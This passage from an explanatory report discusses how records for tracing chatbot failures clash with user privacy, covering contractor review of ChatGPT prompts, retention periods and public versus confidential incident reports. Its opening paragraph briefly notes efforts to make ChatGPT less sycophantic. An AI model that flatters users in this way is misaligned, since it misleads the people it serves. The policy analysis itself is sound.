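Tracing failures requires detailed records, and chatbot records can be unusually intimate. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, which can include sensitive information, to improve OpenAI's models. International Business Times reported in a fuller summary, *Inside Project Lily*, that hundreds of contractors read excerpts and rate alternative answers. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, so the reviews may reduce a known harm.

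OpenAI removes names, addresses and similar details before review, but told Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that its filter can miss unusual identifying information. Reviewers also see a summary of the user's past interactions, which can include location. The setting that makes conversations eligible for review is on by default for individual subscribers, and some users whose chats reached reviewers had asked ChatGPT to keep those chats confidential. Other researchers have shown that people can often be re-identified even after their names are removed.

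Strict limits can also slow the search for faults, as Anthropic's privacy rules did with Claude in 2025. A team can ease this conflict by setting separate rules for each kind of record. Version labels, instructions and the titles of retrieved pages reveal little about a user, so the charity could keep them for years. It could delete the text of ordinary conversations after a few weeks and keep flagged conversations longer under tighter access controls.

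Choosing how long to keep messages is difficult because harm often comes to light late. If the charity deletes messages after 30 days and gets the hospital's register every three months, most of the evidence will be gone before anyone looks for it. In Jim's case it took months to make the connection, and in Tumbler Ridge the shootings came eight months after the first signal. The charity could ask the hospital for monthly data, or let women download their conversations so that a complaint does not depend on the charity's copy. A download could endanger a woman whose husband reads her phone, so it should be her choice.

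### Public reports and candour

Publishing incident reports lets other operators learn from them and lets outsiders check a company's account, but it can also make the reports less candid. A company facing more than 50 lawsuits has a strong reason to ask lawyers to narrow every sentence about causes, and an employee may hesitate to write "we knew about this in June" in a document that will be published. Confidential reports to a regulator might be more truthful, but the people harmed could not read them.

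One solution, which builds on Ezell and colleagues' proposals, is to separate what companies publish from what they give the regulator. A public report could give the date, the failure mode, the number of people affected and the correction, while the regulator could demand the conversations, drafts and names. The law would need to set a minimum content for the public report, because companies could otherwise reduce it to a phrase as uninformative as xAI's "unauthorized modification".

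Employees can also give candid accounts, especially of decisions that leave no trace in a chatbot's logs. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and tells managers to escalate issues promptly. Such a policy makes it safer to speak up, but the company still decides how to respond. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees had already spoken up in June 2025. An outside body able to receive their concerns directly could have reviewed the decision while there was still time to change it.
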